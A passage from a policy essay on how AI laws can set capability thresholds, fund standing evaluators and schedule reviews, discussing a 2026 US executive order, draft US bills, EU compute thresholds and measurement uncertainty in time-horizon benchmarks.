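Legislators can make a rule less dependent on their own impressions by tying duties to a test result, so that the duties apply without a new vote once a model passes the threshold. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026) uses a simple version of this design. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

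If a test understates a model's time horizon by a factor of *k*, the duties start late by

*D* × log₂ *k* months,

where *D* is the doubling time.

| Horizon too low by a factor of | Delay if doubling takes 7 months | Delay if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 | 23 months | 12 months |
| 33 | 35 months | 18 months |

Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark and workplace horizons. If a test understates ability by a given factor, the duties start too late. Faster growth shortens that delay, but the model that triggers the duties is just as far past the intended threshold. If the test overstates ability by the same factor, the duties start too early by the same amount of time, and developers bear costs for models that don't yet pose the danger.

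Some measurements are too imprecise to support a legal threshold. If a law had applied to models with time horizons above 24 hours, regulators couldn't have shown whether it covered Claude Opus 4.6, because the confidence interval for that model ran from well below 24 hours to well above it. A company could also try to avoid the law's requirements by testing its model with too little effort to reveal what it can do. Keeping a benchmark secret makes it harder to train a model on the answers, but it also keeps outside researchers from finding mistakes.

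Other thresholds are easier to measure but less closely related to danger. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A developer can calculate this before training ends, but a smaller model that reasons for longer may be more capable than a larger one. Trahan and Obernolte's draft applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts smaller firms even if they build a dangerous model.

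The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, regulators would need a reliable growth rate, but METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied so much with the method that a company could comply under one method and exceed the limit under another. The draft also allows limits on development inputs. Computing power, for example, is easier to measure, but companies can improve models without using more of it.

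### Standing evaluators

Permanent evaluators can help a government notice new abilities sooner, especially in unreleased models. Trahan and Obernolte's draft would raise the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main evaluator, from $15 million to $100 million. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government staff test models inside the companies before anyone there uses them.

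An evaluator with the wrong tests can give false reassurance. If every team relies on the same benchmark, they will all miss the same danger, and their agreement will look like strong evidence of safety. False alarms are also a problem, because a regulator might halt a harmless model on the evaluator's advice.

Evaluators' independence is also hard to maintain. Under Illinois's law, AI companies pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects the auditors to compete by being easy on their customers. He prefers federal licensing of auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest. Government evaluators face political pressure. In April 2026, officials dismissed the center's new head, a former Anthropic employee, after days in the job (Fortune (2026)).

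Good evaluators also need someone to act on their findings. Bullock points out that the June draft would penalise a developer for refusing an audit, but might not require the developer to fix the problems an auditor found.

### Scheduled reviews

A law can also expire or come up for review on a fixed date, whether or not AI is in the news. The suspension of state laws in Trahan and Obernolte's draft would end in December 2029 if Congress passed the bill in 2026. Trahan calls this a "forcing function" that would make Congress check whether the policy was working. She wanted to avoid a repeat of Section 230, a law that shields internet platforms from liability for what users post and that Congress never had to revisit.

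Three years is a long interval between reviews if horizons double every 3.6 months, because they would grow about a thousandfold in that time. With yearly reviews, they would grow about tenfold. Reviews also depend on good evidence. Legislators who see flat scores on a saturated benchmark may conclude that the old rules are still adequate, while a test that exaggerates progress may lead them to tighten rules that were already strict enough.

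Legislators can also postpone a date they have set, as the EU did nine days before its duties for high-risk AI were due to start. It therefore matters what happens if they do nothing. In Trahan's design, the suspension ends and states regain their powers even if Congress is deadlocked.
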